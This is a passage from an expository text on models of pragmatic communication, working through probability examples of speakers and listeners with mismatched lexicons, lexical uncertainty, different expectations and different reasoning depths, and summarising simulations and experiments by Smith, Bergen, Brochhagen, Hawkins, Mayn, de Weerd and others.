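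Some inferences take more steps. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) uses an example with three faces: one with a moustache, one with glasses and a moustache, and one with glasses and a hat. "Glasses" fits the last two. A listener who hears it should favour the face with glasses and a moustache, because a speaker who meant the other could have said "hat", which fits only that face, whereas "moustache" fits two. With λ = 1, equally likely faces and no penalty on any word, L0 gives the face with glasses and a moustache a probability of 1/2, L2 gives it 3/5 and L4 gives it 9/13, or about 0.69.

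### When the lexicons differ

Now suppose the listener applies "hat" to face A only, perhaps because it takes A's bulky hairstyle for a hat and B's hat for hair. It still applies "glasses" to both faces. The speaker keeps the original lexicon, and neither agent knows that their lexicons differ.

As before, the speaker always says "glasses" for A, and for B says "glasses" a third of the time and "hat" two thirds of the time. The literal listener picks at random when it hears "glasses" and picks A when it hears "hat". It succeeds with probability 1/2 for A and 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 0 = 1/6 for B. The average is 1/3, below the 1/2 it would get by ignoring the words and guessing.

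The pragmatic listener imagines a speaker who uses the listener's own lexicon. That speaker would always say "glasses" for B, and for A would say "glasses" with probability 1/3 and "hat" with probability 2/3. On hearing "glasses", the listener gives A a probability of (1/3)/(4/3) = 1/4 and B a probability of 3/4. On hearing "hat", it picks A. The probability of success is 1/4 for A and 1/3 × 3/4 + 2/3 × 0 = 1/4 for B, so the average is 1/4. This reasoning step lowers success by 1/12, whereas it raised success by the same amount when the lexicons matched.

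The sizes are equal because the listener's lexicon is the speaker's with the two faces exchanged. On any word, this listener picks A exactly as often as a listener with the speaker's lexicon would pick B. Since there are only two faces, the two listeners' success rates add up to 1, so anything that improves the matched pair, including greater depth, worsens the mismatched pair by the same amount. If speaker and listener are one order apart and the higher of the two is at order n, the recursion gives a success rate of (n + 1)/(n + 2) with a shared lexicon and 1/(n + 2) with the exchanged one. At order 4, these are 5/6 and 1/6.

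Sharpness has the same effect. As *Incorporating Pragmatic Reasoning Communication into Emergent Language* (2020) describes, if sharpness grows without limit the recursion becomes iterated best response, in which each agent always makes its single best choice. For the two faces, the success rates are:

| Sharpness λ | Shared lexicon, L0 | Shared lexicon, L2 | Exchanged lexicon, L0 | Exchanged lexicon, L2 |
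|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Unlimited | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Smith and colleagues set λ to 3 in their simulations. At that value, an agent that adds the pragmatic step without checking its partner's lexicon could either gain or lose 18 percentage points.

The speaker can restore the original scores with both listeners by using the listener's actual lexicon instead of its own. For A it then says "glasses" with probability 1/3 and "hat" with probability 2/3, and for B it always says "glasses". With the literal listener, success is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6 for A and 1/2 for B, an average of 2/3. With the pragmatic listener, it is 1/3 × 1/4 + 2/3 × 1 = 3/4 for A and 3/4 for B. However, the speaker now calls a face without a hat "hat". As with the two robots, only one side should make this change, because if the pragmatic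 listener also switches to the speaker's lexicon, success is 1/4 again.

Smith and colleagues note a drawback of this repair. If a speaker fully adopts the listener's point of view, its messages carry no information about its own lexicon, so the listener cannot learn that lexicon from them. The speaker also needs to know what the listener's words mean. If it doesn't, it has to weigh several possible lexicons.

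### What else the speaker could have said

A pragmatic listener draws conclusions from the words a speaker did not use, so it can misinterpret the speaker if it is wrong about which words the speaker had. Suppose the speaker in the faces example has no word for "hat" and says "glasses" for both faces. A literal listener is right half the time on each. A pragmatic listener who thinks "hat" was available gives A a probability of 3/4, so it is right about A three times in four and about B one time in four. Its average accuracy is still 1/2, but it identifies B half as often as the literal listener does. Here the speaker has only an ambiguous signal for B, while the listener believes that an unambiguous one exists. *The treachery of words*, a Radboud University thesis based on simulations of agents with ambiguous and unequal lexicons, identifies this situation as difficult for pragmatic reasoning.

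The lecture slides *Agent-based Modeling* include a case where only the literal listener identifies the right object. The speaker refers to a blue square with a two-part signal. The first part fits the blue square and an object X, and the second fits the blue square and an object Y. For each part, the literal listener gives each fitting object 1/2, then adds up the scores, so the blue square gets 1 and the others get 1/2 each. The pragmatic listener reasons that a speaker who meant X could only have used the first part, but one who meant the blue square could have used either. It therefore gives X 2/3 and the blue square 1/3 for the first part. The same reasoning gives Y 2/3 and the blue square 1/3 for the second, so all three objects tie at 2/3. If the signal has a third part that also fits the blue square and Y, then Y gets 1.2 and the blue square 1.05, so the pragmatic listener picks Y.

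This listener makes the error because it interprets each part as if it were the whole message and then adds the scores. Multiplying them would have given the right answer, since X and Y each fail to fit at least one part and would score 0. Another remedy is to let the speaker's alternatives include combinations, as in the game in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, where a message can name the target's shape, its colour or both. A pragmatic listener therefore needs the right set of possible messages as well as the right lexicon.

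### Why ambiguity can help

In the shared-lexicon example, ambiguity only hurts communication, since the pair would have scored 1 if "glasses" had meant only A. But in a 2018 talk to the German Society for Cognitive Science, *Ambiguity helps higher-order pragmatic reasoners communicate*, Blokpoel, Dingemanse and colleagues argued that ambiguity helps agents that reason about each other. Koçak, Park and Puranam (2021) reached a related result with computational models in *Ambiguity Can Compensate for Semantic Differences in Human-AI communication*. Ambiguity and semantic differences each make communication harder on their own, but in these models ambiguity can make up for the differences.

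These results cannot hold for every pair of lexicons. If the listener's lexicon has no systematic relation to the speaker's, the agents do no better on average than if they guessed, however ambiguous the words are and however deeply the agents reason. Ambiguity can help in a single exchange only if the two lexicons are more alike than they would be by chance.

Two lexicons for the faces show how it can help. The speaker has the usual one, in which "glasses" fits both faces and "hat" fits only B. For the listener, "glasses" fits only A and "hat" fits both. They disagree on two of the four entries in the table, as many as in the failing example, but the outcome is very different:

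1. For A, the speaker says "glasses", and either listener picks A.
2. For B, the speaker says "glasses" a third of the time, and either listener wrongly picks A.
3. The other two thirds of the time it says "hat". The literal listener then picks B with probability 1/2, so success on B is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 and the average is (1 + 1/3)/2 = 2/3.
4. The pragmatic listener reasons that a speaker who meant A would have said "hat" only a third of the time, while one who meant B would always have said it. It picks B with probability 1/(4/3) = 3/4, so success on B is 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 and the average is (1 + 1/2)/2 = 3/4.

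These are the same scores as with a shared lexicon. Each lexicon has a word that fits both faces, and reasoning narrows that word to the face that the other word does not fit. The speaker's "glasses" narrows to A and the listener's "hat" narrows to B, so both agents move towards using "glasses" for A and "hat" for B. In the failing example, the speaker's "glasses" narrowed to A and the listener's "glasses" narrowed to B. Reasoning helps or harms depending on whether the agents narrow their ambiguous words in compatible ways.

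Other pairs of lexicons show that ambiguity can cut either way:

| Speaker: "glasses" / "hat" | Listener: "glasses" / "hat" | Entries that differ | Success with L0 | Success with L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both / B | both / A | 2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| both / B | A / both | 2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| A / B | A / A | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A / B | A / both | 1 | 3/4 | 7/8 |
| both / B | both / both | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

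In the third row every word has exactly one meaning, so two differing entries give one word the wrong meaning, and reasoning cannot recover the right one. Ambiguous lexicons with the same number of differences can do better, as in the second row, or worse, as in the first. If the listener adds A as a second sense of "hat", a speaker with precise words does well, and the pragmatic step recovers half of the loss from the extra sense. When the speaker's words are ambiguous, as in the last row, the same addition leaves the listener with two words that can each mean anything.

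Simulations with larger lexicons also gave mixed results. In *The treachery of words*, pragmatic reasoning alone accounted for much of the agents' success, even though their lexicons differed and they got no explicit feedback on what the speaker had meant. When the lexicons differed greatly, the agents still misunderstood each other and needed further conversation to resolve the misunderstandings. In *A simple repair mechanism can alleviate computational demands of pragmatic reasoning*, van Arkel, Woensdregt and colleagues (2020) found that letting listeners signal trouble reduced computation but made exchanges longer, so conversation can also replace some of the reasoning.

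Ambiguity in lexicons can also hedge slightly against a mismatch, but deeper reasoning removes this protection. With their noisy lexicons, the two warehouse robots succeed at a rate of 0.82 when the lexicons match and 0.18 when they are opposite, compared with 1 and 0 without noise. If both robots apply the recursion with λ = 3, the sender at order one and the receiver at order two, their use of messages becomes nearly deterministic. Success then rises to 0.997 with matching lexicons and falls to 0.003 with opposite ones.

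Koçak and colleagues' "adaptive ambiguity" hypothesis suggests that a machine meeting a new user should begin with a moderately ambiguous code. A first meeting leaves time for the code to change, which the faces example does not allow. Ambiguity could plausibly help agents that learn only from success, because a pair that succeeds in 18% of rounds has something to reinforce, while a pair with opposite, noiseless codes never succeeds.

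When agents perceive different things, the recursion favours precision instead. *The division of labor in communication* (2018) considers a speaker who knows that the listener can see objects hidden from the speaker. It proves, under fairly mild conditions, that the possibility of hidden objects shifts the speaker towards the more specific of two descriptions, meaning the one that fits a proper subset of the objects the other fits. Suppose "square" and "blue square" each single out the target among the visible objects, and there is no penalty for length. At λ = 1, a speaker who ignores hidden objects uses them equally often. If there is an even chance that a hidden object is a green square, L0 hears "square" and gives the target a probability of 1/2 if the green square is there and 1 if it is not. Averaging the log term over the two cases gives "square" a score of 2^(−1/2) ≈ 0.71, against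 1 for "blue square", so the speaker chooses the longer description 59% of the time.

This theorem assumes that both parties use the same lexicon. In the failing faces example, the listener misreads "hat", the more specific word. The speaker there would do better to say "glasses" every time, which would give a success rate of 1/2 with either listener. Extra detail guards against confusion with objects that the speaker cannot see, but it backfires when the listener interprets that detail differently.

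The abundance of ambiguous words in human languages is weak evidence that ambiguity helps. In *Modelling cultural evolution of pragmatic communication when language co-develops with perspective-taking*, Kapron-King, Kirby and Woensdregt simulated generations of agents, each of which had to infer its teacher's lexicon and perspective, and whether the teacher was speaking literally or pragmatically. Nothing in the model rewarded successful communication or any other behaviour, yet languages with underspecified words and pragmatic users were a more likely outcome than languages with one meaning per word and literal users. Kapron-King and colleagues attribute this to the mistakes learners make. A learner can easily mistake a literal speaker for a pragmatic one with a different lexicon, but it rarely makes the reverse mistake, because only pragmatic speakers vary their words with the context.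 Once a population becomes pragmatic, it therefore tends to stay pragmatic, whether or not its ambiguous words help communication.

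## Reasoning under uncertainty about the partner's lexicon

A speaker that does not know the listener's lexicon can consider several that the listener might have and give each a probability. Linguists and psychologists call such a distribution lexical uncertainty. Each time the listener responds, the speaker can update the distribution by Bayes' rule, according to how well each lexicon would have predicted the response:

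P(ℓ | replies) ∝ P(ℓ) Π_i P(reply i | word i, ℓ).

Here ℓ is a candidate lexicon and P(ℓ) is its probability before any replies. A listener can do the same with the speaker's words, provided it later learns what the speaker meant.

### What a reply reveals

In the example of the two faces, the speaker's "glasses" fits both A and B, and its "hat" fits only B. Suppose the speaker thinks the listener is equally likely to share this lexicon or to have the exchanged one, where "hat" fits only A. The speaker says "glasses" and a pragmatic listener picks A. At λ = 1, a listener with the shared lexicon does this with probability 3/4, and one with the exchanged lexicon with probability 1/4. The probability of the shared lexicon therefore rises from 1/2 to

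(1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 3/4.

If the listener picks A on hearing "glasses" a second time, the same calculation raises the probability from 3/4 to 9/10. The speaker has learned what "hat" probably means to the listener without using the word.

This works only because the listener considers the word the speaker did not use. A literal listener with either lexicon picks a face at random on hearing "glasses", so the speaker can't infer its lexicon from its choice. If the speaker is also unsure of the listener's depth, and considers literal and pragmatic listeners equally likely, two picks of A raise the probability of the shared lexicon only to 13/18, or about 0.72.

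| Listener | Picks A on "glasses" | Picks A on "hat" |
|---|---|---|
| Shared lexicon, literal | 1/2 | 0 |
| Shared lexicon, pragmatic | 3/4 | 0 |
| Exchanged lexicon, literal | 1/2 | 1 |
| Exchanged lexicon, pragmatic | 1/4 | 1 |
| "Glasses" means only A and "hat" only B, literal | 1 | 0 |

Saying "hat" would immediately distinguish the shared lexicon from the exchanged one, at either depth. The test would not lower the chance of success, since at even odds each word has a 1/2 chance of success for either face. But "hat" does not distinguish the second row from the last, where the listener is literal and "glasses" means only A. Those two rows can be told apart only if the listener picks B on hearing "glasses", which becomes rare as reasoning gets sharper. At λ = 3 the pragmatic listener picks A 90% of the time, so the probability of ten A picks in a row is 0.35. It is then hard to tell whether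 a listener is taking a narrow meaning literally or narrowing a broad one by reasoning.

Children face the same difficulty when they learn "some". Smith and colleagues simulated a learner who knew "all" but had heard "some" used only to mean "some but not all", and had to decide whether "some" literally covers "all" too. The learner kept substantial probability on the broader meaning, because a pragmatic speaker with that meaning would have produced the same examples. In another simulation, the learner heard the new word "dax" while seeing an unfamiliar object and a ball, whose name it knew. It assigned a probability of about 75% to the speaker meaning the unfamiliar object, since a speaker who meant the ball would have said "ball", but it became no more confident that "dax" was literally that object's name. This may explain why children often guess what such words refer to but then fail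 to retain them.

### Two paradoxes

These inferences fail when each agent also accounts for the other's uncertainty. Suppose a listener, perhaps a child, assigns equal probability to the shared and exchanged lexicons and averages its pragmatic interpretations over them. On hearing "glasses", it gives face A a probability of 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/2. On hearing "hat", it gives face A a probability of 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. A speaker who knows the correct lexicon and wants this listener to succeed therefore has no reason to prefer either word for either face.

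A speaker with the opposite lexicon would do the same. The listener therefore learns nothing about the speaker's lexicon from the words, and stays at even odds however long the conversation lasts. This is the first of Smith and colleagues' two paradoxes.

Their other paradox arises because the speaker does not normally know how uncertain the listener is. With two candidate lexicons, the listener's uncertainty is a single number between 0 and 1, the probability of the shared lexicon. The speaker's uncertainty about that number is a curve over that range. A listener who is unsure of the speaker's curve needs a distribution over curves, and the speaker then needs a distribution over those distributions. The ordinary recursion from L0 to S1 to L2 also has no natural end, but each of its steps takes the same amount of work. Here each step is larger than the last, and the calculation soon becomes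 impossible even in principle. If the agents stop adding uncertainty at some level, the first paradox returns.

Smith and colleagues add that the basic model does not connect the lexicon an agent uses for speaking with the one it uses for listening. The model therefore allows successful misunderstandings, although people almost never converse that way.

### Assuming that everyone else knows

Smith and colleagues escape the paradoxes by dropping the assumption that agents are fully rational. Each agent does not know the correct lexicon, but assumes that there is one, that everyone else knows it, and that everyone else thinks the agent knows it too. They describe this as a kind of "social anxiety". The imagined partner has no uncertainty, so there are no priors over priors. The imagined speaker uses the correct lexicon and does not adapt to the listener's ignorance, so its words are informative.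 The same lexicon governs both speaking and listening.

Let D_L be the listener's data, consisting of words w_i and the objects o_i that the speaker meant by them. With three orders of reasoning, the fewest that produce all the effects Smith and colleagues wanted to explain, the listener uses

L(o | w) = Σ_ℓ L2(o | w, ℓ) P(ℓ | D_L), where P(ℓ | D_L) ∝ P(ℓ) Π_i S1(w_i | o_i, ℓ).

The speaker's data D_S consist of its own words and the objects r_i that the listener picked in reply. It uses

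S(w | o) ∝ exp(λ [log Σ_ℓ L2(o | w, ℓ) P(ℓ | D_S) − c(w)]), where P(ℓ | D_S) ∝ P(ℓ) Π_i L2(r_i | w_i, ℓ).

(The original formulas have integrals instead of sums, because the lexicon's entries vary continuously.)

For a child learning from adults, the assumptions are nearly true, since adults know the language and only partly adapt to the child. Suppose an adult with the original lexicon says "glasses" for face A, and the child then sees that the adult meant A. S1 would always say "glasses" for A with the original lexicon, but only a third of the time with the exchanged one. The child's probability that the adult has the original lexicon therefore rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

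If both parties are uncertain, the assumptions are false, and each agent learns from a partner who knows no more than it does. Suppose both start at even odds and the target is A. The speaker has no reason to prefer either word, so it says "glasses" by chance, and the listener guesses the target.

- **The listener picks A.** Both now think, with probability 3/4, that "hat" means B. At λ = 1 their chance of success in the next round is 4/7.
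- **The listener picks B.** The speaker takes this as a sign that "hat" means A and gives that a probability of 3/4. The listener finds out that the target was A and gives a probability of 3/4 to "hat" meaning B. Their chance of success falls to 3/7, worse than if the listener ignored the words.

Neither agent had any real evidence, because the word and the guess were both random. Another error can make them swap beliefs and still disagree. If the target is A again, the speaker will probably say "hat" and the listener will probably pick B. The speaker then concludes that "hat" means B, while the listener learns the target and concludes that "hat" means A. With all-or-nothing lexicons, both are now certain and cannot recover. Smith and colleagues use lexicon entries strictly between 0 and 1, so no single observation rules out a lexicon.

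Smith and colleagues simulated a naming game between a speaker and a listener in fixed roles, with two words and two objects or three of each. All lexicons were equally likely at the start, and λ was 3. Averaged over 300 dialogues, success began at chance and rose quickly, and the pairs tended towards one word per object. Unlucky early guesses could lead a pair to believe in contradictory lexicons, though pairs generally recovered. Smith and colleagues also show one run of each game that converged only weakly, over 10 turns with two objects and 20 with three. They compare the results with earlier findings about people but report no new human data.

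### Lexical uncertainty in a single message

Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2016), in *Pragmatic reasoning through semantic inference*, apply lexical uncertainty to one message between people who speak the same language. Both know the broad meaning of each word, but the speaker might be using it in a narrower sense. The candidate lexicons include every way of narrowing the words that leaves each with some meaning. The pragmatic listener averages over them:

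L2(o | w) ∝ P(o) Σ_ℓ P(ℓ) S1(w | o, ℓ).

In the two-face example, "hat" fits only B, but "glasses" could fit both faces, only A or only B. In those three lexicons, S1 says "glasses" for A with probability 1, 1 and 0, and for B with probability 1/3, 0 and 1/2. Because no word fits A in the last lexicon, the model adds a very costly utterance that fits everything, which hardly affects the other figures. If the three lexicons are equally likely, a listener who hears "glasses" gives A a probability of 2/(2 + 5/6) = 12/17, or about 0.71, and so favours A almost as strongly as when the lexicon is known, where the probability is 0.75.

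The uncertainty matters more when two expressions have the same literal meaning. "Lee stopped the car" and "Lee got the car to stop" describe the same event, but the longer one suggests that Lee did it in an unusual way. The basic recursion cannot produce this difference in interpretation. Bergen and colleagues prove that if two utterances have the same literal meaning, a listener at any depth interprets them identically, even if one takes more effort to say.

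They show how uncertainty breaks the tie with a short and a long expression that can each mean something frequent (probability 2/3) or something rare (1/3). The costs are 1 and 2, and λ is 4. Two of the nine possible lexicons show where the difference comes from:

- **The long expression means only the rare thing, and the short one means either.** If the speaker means the rare thing, the short expression gives a literal listener only a 1/3 chance. The speaker pays for the long one about 60% of the time.
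- **The long expression means only the frequent thing, and the short one means either.** If the speaker means the frequent thing, the short expression already gives a 2/3 chance. The speaker uses the long one only about 8% of the time.

The long expression is worth the extra effort mainly when the speaker means the rare thing. By averaging over the lexicons, the listener weakly associates the long expression with the rare meaning, and further orders of reasoning strengthen this association.

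In this model, only the listener at the first pragmatic step is uncertain about the lexicon. Speakers at later steps know how that listener averages over lexicons, so the model needs no priors over priors. But this also rules out learning the partner's lexicon because, as Smith and colleagues point out, the uncertainty belongs to agents that the real speaker and listener only imagine.

Bergen and colleagues ran a small experiment on a related prediction, that "some or all" suggests the speaker does not know which is true. Participants read about Laura, who had received ten letters and might not have had time to open them all. She reported either that "some" or that "some or all" of the letters contained cheques. Readers of "some" were more likely than readers of "some or all" to conclude that she had looked inside all ten, and less likely to think that every letter she opened contained a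 cheque. This confirms the direction of the effect, but not the model's probabilities. Bergen and colleagues also cite their 2012 experiment, in which people paired costly signals with rare meanings in single rounds of a signalling game.

Smith and colleagues had their agents play a repeated version of the game with two words, one easy to produce and one hard, and two objects, one of which was the target 80% of the time. Before any learning, the speaker used the easy word 88% of the time for the common object and 46% of the time for the rare one. A fully rational listener would discount this pattern, because it would recognise that the speaker does not know the lexicon. The convention-based listener is certain that the speaker does know it, so it takes the pattern as evidence of an existing rule. After 30 turns, both agents in nearly 70% of pairs treated "easy word for common object" as the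 literal meaning, even when the experimenters made the objects equally common. Under 20% of pairs had settled on the reverse, which takes more effort to use, and the rest had not agreed.

Assuming that the partner knows the lexicon therefore makes agents overconfident, but it also helps them settle on a convention, usually the one that takes less effort to use. This assumption also leads to the testable prediction that inferences depending on uncertainty, such as the one from a longer phrase to a rarer meaning, should become literal meanings more often than the inference from "some" to "not all".

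### The same lexicon with different expectations

Two agents can share a lexicon and still interpret an ambiguous word differently, because they expect different things. Brochhagen (2018), in *Signaling Under Uncertainty*, models this case. There are two states, a precise word for each, and a shorter word that fits both. A literal listener resolves the short word by its own expectations about the states, which the speaker does not know. If θ is a possible set of expectations, the speaker uses

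S(w | o) ∝ exp(λ [Σ_θ P(θ) L0(o | w, θ) − c(w)]).

Using a precise word lowers the speaker's score by 0.4, and using the short word lowers it by 0.1. A precise word always succeeds, so it scores 0.6. The short word scores its chance of success minus 0.1, so it is better only if that chance exceeds 0.7. After each round, the speaker learns whether it succeeded and raises the probability of any θ that made the outcome likely. Both agents also adjust their expectations to the states they encounter.

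A precise word succeeds whatever the listener expects, so using one tells the speaker nothing about the listener's expectations. A speaker who thinks the short word has a 1/2 chance of success uses it in only about 2% of rounds at λ = 20, the value in Brochhagen's simulations. The speaker may therefore never find out that the listener has come to expect the common state. In 10,000 simulated pairs, with one state occurring 90% of the time, the speaker's average expected payoff after 50 rounds was 0.72. Using only precise words guarantees 0.6, and the best strategy yields 0.87. When Brochhagen had speakers assume that the listener was also learning which state was common, the average rose to 0.87. But when the states were equally common, the same change lowered the average from 0.61 to 0.58, because speakers took risks that reduced their payoff.

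Brochhagen fitted the model to data from an experiment by Kanwal and colleagues with 40 people in 20 pairs. Participants could use a short word, "zop", for either of two objects, or a longer word specific to each. Longer words took more time to send, and one object was the target in 24 of each speaker's 32 rounds. The model gave each person a sharpness λ and one of two starting attitudes. Cautious speakers thought the listener could expect anything, while risky ones assumed the listener's expectations were roughly the same as their own.

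The pairs communicated successfully in 93.8% of the 1,280 rounds, but participants varied widely. Eleven reserved "zop" for the common object, as efficiency would suggest, four used it for the rare one and seven avoided it. Ten followed no single strategy, and eight failed more than three times. The model's root mean square error was 0.13 for the first group, 0.14 for those who avoided "zop" and 0.37 for those who often failed. One participant who had chosen the longer words wrote, "I know it takes time but I prefer to be safe than sorry". The model could not explain why four people began by using "zop" for the rare object, though it matched their later choices. The study tests the model against individual choices in detail, but Brochhagen estimated the model's settings from those same choices.

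Different expectations can also produce the same choices as deeper reasoning. A literal listener who shares the speaker's lexicon for the faces but expects A three times out of four picks A with probability 3/4 on hearing "glasses" and always picks B on hearing "hat". A pragmatic listener with even expectations does the same, so no number of replies could tell them apart. Moving the hat from B to A would distinguish them, because the pragmatic listener would then usually pick B on hearing "glasses", while the one who expects A would still usually pick A.

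### Beliefs about partners and communities

A speaker who has learned one partner's lexicon must decide how much of it to expect from the next person. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, model this decision with two layers of belief. The lexicon of partner k is ℓ_k, and Θ describes how lexicons are distributed in the community. After observing data D_k from that partner, the agent updates both:

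P(ℓ_k, Θ | D_k) ∝ P(D_k | ℓ_k) P(ℓ_k | Θ) P(Θ).

The first factor measures how well a lexicon explains the partner's behaviour, and the second measures how common that lexicon is in the community. P(Θ) concerns how people differ, not what they believe about one another's beliefs, so it does not lead to a regress of priors over priors.

Suppose some fraction of people use "hat" for B, and the speaker initially considers every fraction from 0 to 1 equally likely. If a long conversation establishes that the first partner uses "hat" for B, the speaker should give the next stranger a 2/3 probability of doing the same. This probability rises to 3/4 after two such partners and 4/5 after three. If the speaker kept entirely separate beliefs about each partner, which Hawkins and colleagues call no pooling, it would give every stranger a probability of 1/2. If it assumed that everyone shared one lexicon,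 called complete pooling, it would be certain after the first partner that every stranger uses "hat" for B.

Leaving out the weights that balance clarity against effort, the speaker chooses words by

S(w | o) ∝ exp(λ Σ_ℓ P(ℓ_k = ℓ) [log L0(o | w, ℓ) − c(w)]).

Smith and colleagues average the listener's probabilities and then take the logarithm, whereas this speaker takes the logarithms first and then averages them. The logarithm of a probability near zero is a very large negative number, so even a small risk of complete misunderstanding sharply lowers this speaker's average. Suppose the speaker means B, words carry no penalty, and the literal listener chooses at random 1% of the time. A speaker who averages probabilities prefers "hat" to "glasses" when the probability that "hat" means B to the listener is above 50%, while one who averages logarithms needs that probability to be above about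 87%.

Such caution can explain why people begin with long descriptions of unfamiliar objects and shorten them later. In one simulation, two words each had a 55% chance of meaning the target to the listener. Either word alone had a 45% chance of misleading the listener. Together they would mislead only if both were wrong, which had about a 20% chance of happening. If they contradicted each other, the listener would guess. As the speaker became surer of what the words meant to the listener, the second word no longer helped enough to justify a longer description. Over 1,000 simulated pairs, the average description fell from about 1.5 words to about 1.

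The agents can still form opposite beliefs after an error, for the same reason as in Smith and colleagues' model: the speaker learns from the listener's pick and the listener from the intended target. Hawkins and colleagues found that forgetting helps. With no discount on old evidence, accuracy rose quickly but levelled off below perfect coordination. With too steep a discount, pairs could not build up a shared history. Most of their simulations discount each observation by a factor of 0.8 per round, so one from ten rounds ago has about a tenth of the weight of the latest. (The published formula multiplies the likelihoods by these weights, which would have no effect after normalisation. They need to be exponents.)

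Hawkins and colleagues tested the model's prediction that pairs of people would settle on broader word meanings when they didn't need to distinguish similar objects. They recruited 278 people, and 127 pairs finished a game with eight objects and 16 invented words. In one condition speakers never had to distinguish the two most similar objects of a kind, and in another they always did. Pairs used an average of 5.5 different words per block in the first condition and 8.3 in the second. In a test afterwards, people in the first condition listed an average of 2.3 words that each covered two objects, compared with 0.04 in the second. The model predicts this difference because its listener assumes that a word chosen in the presence of a similar object does not also apply to that object. However, people learned more slowly than the simulated agents when they had to make fine distinctions, and 29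 pairs were still below 75% accuracy in the last quarter of the game.

The other prediction concerned new partners. Hawkins and colleagues put 92 people into 23 groups of four, and each person played with the other three in turn, describing the same four abstract shapes in ordinary English. Descriptions got shorter as a pair played together and longer again when the partner changed, but the opening descriptions also got shorter from one partner to the next. In the simulations, only the two-layer model reliably produced both the lengthening after a change and the shorter openings over time. People who were not currently partners also came to use more of the same words. Complete pooling predicted that agreement between current partners would drop after the first change of partner, from 99% to 85% in the simulation, but no such drop occurred in the experiment.

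The openings might also have become shorter because people got better at describing the shapes with practice. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that practice combined with partner-specific learning could produce the same pattern of lengths. Their best evidence against this is that the members of each group converged on similar words, which differed from group to group. Practice alone would not explain that difference.

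People also use cues about a partner's group before they have any replies to learn from. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) reviews experiments in which British listeners heard words such as "bonnet", which usually means part of a car in Britain and a hat in America. Listeners gave the American meaning more often when the speaker had an American accent. They did so even when the word itself was made accent-neutral and only the surrounding words had an accent, so they were responding to who was speaking and not just to how the word sounded. When several speakers took turns in random order, listeners switched meanings to match each one. An accent identifies a group smaller than the language community but larger than one person, and Hawkins and colleagues note that their model could include a layer for such groups between Θ and ℓ_k.

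## Partners who reason to different depths

Two agents can agree on what every word means and still misread each other if one reasons further than the other. In the two-face example, "glasses" fits both A and B, and "hat" fits only B. Suppose the speaker and listener share this lexicon. A pragmatic and very sharp listener who hears "glasses" is certain that the speaker means A, because a speaker who meant B would have said "hat".

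But suppose the speaker is at order zero and picks at random among the true words. It says "glasses" every time it means A and half the time it means B, and the listener mistakes this random choice for a deliberate one. If the faces are equally common, A is still the better guess, and this listener succeeds in 75% of rounds, compared with 62.5% for a literal listener who picks at random. If B is the target four times in five, however, two thirds of this speaker's uses of "glasses" mean B, but the listener still picks A whenever it hears the word. It succeeds in 60% of rounds, whereas a literal listener who always picks the likelier face succeeds in 80%.

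A listener that reasons too little makes the opposite mistake. A pragmatic speaker that always chooses the most informative word says "hat" when it means B, so it says "glasses" only when it means A. A literal listener that hears "glasses" still has to guess between A and B.

A listener who is unsure of the speaker's depth can allow for both kinds of speaker. Let q be the probability that the speaker is a sharp pragmatic one and not a random one. For equally common faces,

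P(A | "glasses") = 1 / (1 + (1 − q)/2) = 2/(3 − q),

which rises from 2/3 for a speaker who is certainly literal to 1 for one who is certainly pragmatic. Mayn (2026), in *The Dynamics of Pragmatics*, proposes this model and tests people on a game with the same structure. The message "red" fits a red square and a red triangle, and the speaker has a message for "triangle" but none for "square". The square therefore takes the place of face A.

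In one of Mayn's experiments, 160 people divided 100 points among the possible targets. Half believed the messages came from another adult, and half believed they came from a four-year-old. The square got an average of 70.7 points in the adult group and 62.2 in the child group. Some people in both groups split their points evenly between the two red shapes, but more did so in the child group. In another experiment, people who believed a simple program was choosing true messages at random also mostly read "red" literally, although the right answer for such a speaker is 2/3. People who doubt a speaker's depth often seem to skip the reasoning instead of adjusting q.

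With experience, people also learn how deeply a speaker reasons. When Mayn gave participants messages from two speakers, the participants grew surer of their interpretations with the more competent speaker and less sure with the other. The modelling suggests that they sometimes judged speakers unfairly, changing their opinion after messages that looked ambiguous to them even when those messages were unambiguous from the speaker's point of view.

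### One step above the partner

*Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015) points out that the best response to a partner at order k is to reason at order k + 1. The orders are built so that an agent at order k + 1 predicts what a partner at order k will do and chooses the best reply. An agent at any other order bases its reply on a wrong assumption about its partner's order. In the warehouse, when robot B was at order zero, robot A succeeded at order one and failed again at order two.

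The rule assumes that the partner's order stays fixed. If both agents start at order zero and apply the rule, each moves to order one. Each then finds that the other is at order one and moves to order two, and they can continue indefinitely without ever being one order apart. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, give the example of two cars that meet on a narrow road and both swerve to the same side.

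The rule requires each agent to reason one order above the other, so no pair of orders can satisfy it for both. This may not matter once they succeed. When robot A translates and robot B does not, B scores every time and gains nothing by reasoning further. The danger arises when both agents see a failure and both correct for it.

### The Tacit Communication Game

De Weerd and colleagues simulated agents that have to invent signals and can reason to different depths. A Sender and a Receiver each start with a token in the centre of a three-by-three board. Only the Sender knows the tile where each token should end up. It moves its token first, and the route is its only message. The Receiver then moves its token. Both learn whether the round succeeded, but after a failure the Receiver is not told which tile was right.

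The tiles are numbered 1 to 9 from the top left. In an example round, the Sender should finish on tile 1 and the Receiver on tile 3. The Sender goes right, up, left and left, passing through tile 3 and ending on tile 1. The Receiver guesses tile 6, so the round fails.

- **A Sender at order zero** treats the Receiver like a coffee machine with unlabelled buttons. This route produced tile 6, so it will produce tile 6 again.
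- **A Receiver at order zero** learns only that tile 6 was wrong for this route, so next time it will go somewhere else.
- **A Receiver at order one** works out what the Sender has just concluded. If the Sender uses the route again, it must want tile 6.
- **A Sender at order one** works out what a Receiver at order zero has concluded, and expects any tile except 6.

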